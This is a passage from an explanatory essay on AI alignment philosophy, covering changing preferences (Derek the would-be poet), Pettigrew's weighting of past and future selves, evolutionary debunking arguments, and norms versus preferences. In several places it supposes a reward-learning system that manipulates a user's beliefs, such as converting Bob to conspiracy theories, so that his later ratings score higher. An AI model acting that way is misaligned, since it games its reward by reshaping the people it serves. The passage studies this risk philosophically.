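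Using a person's initial ratings can lead them into a situation they will hate, even though the system gains nothing by changing those ratings. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that followed his initial ratings would push him into poetry and keep him there, while he rated every step at −10.

The same numbers can also describe welcome influence. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves, most people would want the system to go ahead. The formula gives the same result in both cases. Carroll and colleagues point out that state augmentation, which here means adding Bob's state of mind to the inputs, doesn't help either. It produces one fixed function that gives −100 for the sceptic and 100 for the believer, but we would still have to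 decide which of them to please.

Butlin's innate reward function avoids some of these cases, since conspiracy theories presumably don't change Bob's innate rewards. Carroll and colleagues instead count whatever a reward-learning method would infer from a person at the time as that person's reward function, including the effects of beliefs and moods. But puberty and perhaps drug use do change what is rewarding in itself, so the problem remains for a teenager or an addict.

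The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). When people make a choice, they should take a weighted average of how their past, present and future selves would rate the outcome. Past selves get some weight, for example if they made sacrifices that the present self benefits from. Suppose Derek's past and present selves rate a poet's life at 10, his future self rates it at −10, and they all rate the alternative at 0. If the future self has weight w, poetry scores

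10(1 − w) − 10w = 10 − 20w

so Derek should become a poet if w is below one half.

This forces Derek to take his later misery into account without letting it decide everything. But he still has to choose w, and the sum assumes that a 10 represents the same value for each of his selves. The method also offers little protection against manipulation. If a system could make Bob's future self rate conspiracy theories at 1,000, converting him would have a positive score whenever w was above one eleventh. Pettigrew's method is more convincing for people making their own choices than for a machine that can influence who they become.

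### Whether their origin discredits our rewards

Natural selection favoured rewards that led to descendants, which gives us a reason to doubt that they are a guide to what is good. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an *evolutionary debunking argument*. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, introduce it with a thought experiment based on one by Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true (one species is in fact native there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. The argument about values has the same structure:

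1. Natural selection strongly shaped our values.
2. Natural selection doesn't track the truth about what is good.
3. Therefore our values are unjustified.

The first premise is controversial for moral beliefs, which people learn partly from each other, but much safer for innate rewards, which natural selection shaped more directly.

Sharon Street defended the second premise in 2006. Seeing cliffs accurately helped our ancestors survive, so we have some reason to trust our eyes. Street argued that we have no comparable reason to think that knowing the truth about values helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched that truth.

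The conclusion is only that our values lack support, not that they are false. A reward, such as the pleasure of sugar, isn't a claim about anything, so it can't be false. The argument applies to the inference from "this is rewarding" to "this is good for me".

The usual reply is that where something came from doesn't settle what it is worth. Someone who took the pill could look up baobabs in a botany book, and we could look for independent evidence that friendship is good for people. But any evidence we found, such as that people with friends live longer, would count only if long life is good, and natural selection shaped that value too. This makes the most ambitious version of the argument hard to answer, but Dale and Saad suggest that it may also be a reason to reject that version, since keeping most of our beliefs may be more reasonable than giving up so many at once. Narrower versions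 are easier to accept. For example, we can doubt that sugar is as good for us as it is rewarding, because we can compare its effects on health now with the reasons natural selection favoured a taste for it.

Street's own response was to give up the idea that truths about value are independent of our attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Nobody thinks that our history has given us false beliefs about how to use a fork, because the rules depend on what people accept. If what is good for a person similarly depends on their attitudes, the origin of those attitudes doesn't discredit them. But this is a better defence of what people endorse on reflection than of their reward functions. Someone who takes naltrexone to stay off heroin has a negative attitude towards the drug, even if their reward function favours it.

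### Norms in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people's preferences are also the wrong standard. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and a bare preference leaves the reasons out. Suppose a woman avoids ice cream because her doctor told her to, and the doctor then withdraws the advice. A friend who knew her reason would offer her some, while a machine that had recorded only her preference would keep withholding it. The theory of rational choice also doesn't help to decide which preferences are acceptable, because it requires them to be consistent, and a cruel person's preferences can meet that requirement.

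The paper proposes instead that AI systems follow norms suited to their roles, which the people they affect would negotiate and agree on. For example, a good assistant might remind Alice of her earlier request, then order the burger if she still wanted it. It would not covertly influence her to stop worrying about her health. A norm against manipulation applies whichever version of Alice is giving the ratings, so the system doesn't have to decide which one is the real Alice.

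The best reply in defense of preferences is that norms need a justification too. When people negotiate over norms, they presumably argue for the ones they would prefer to live under. Norms can also be bad for the people they govern. In 1850, a woman in England who wanted to study law went against widely accepted norms about her role, and her preference was a good reason to question them.

A defender of preferences can also appeal to what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. This resolves the ice cream case, because a fully informed woman would know that her doctor had withdrawn the advice. It doesn't resolve Derek's case, because he could know everything about both lives and still want to be a poet until he became one.
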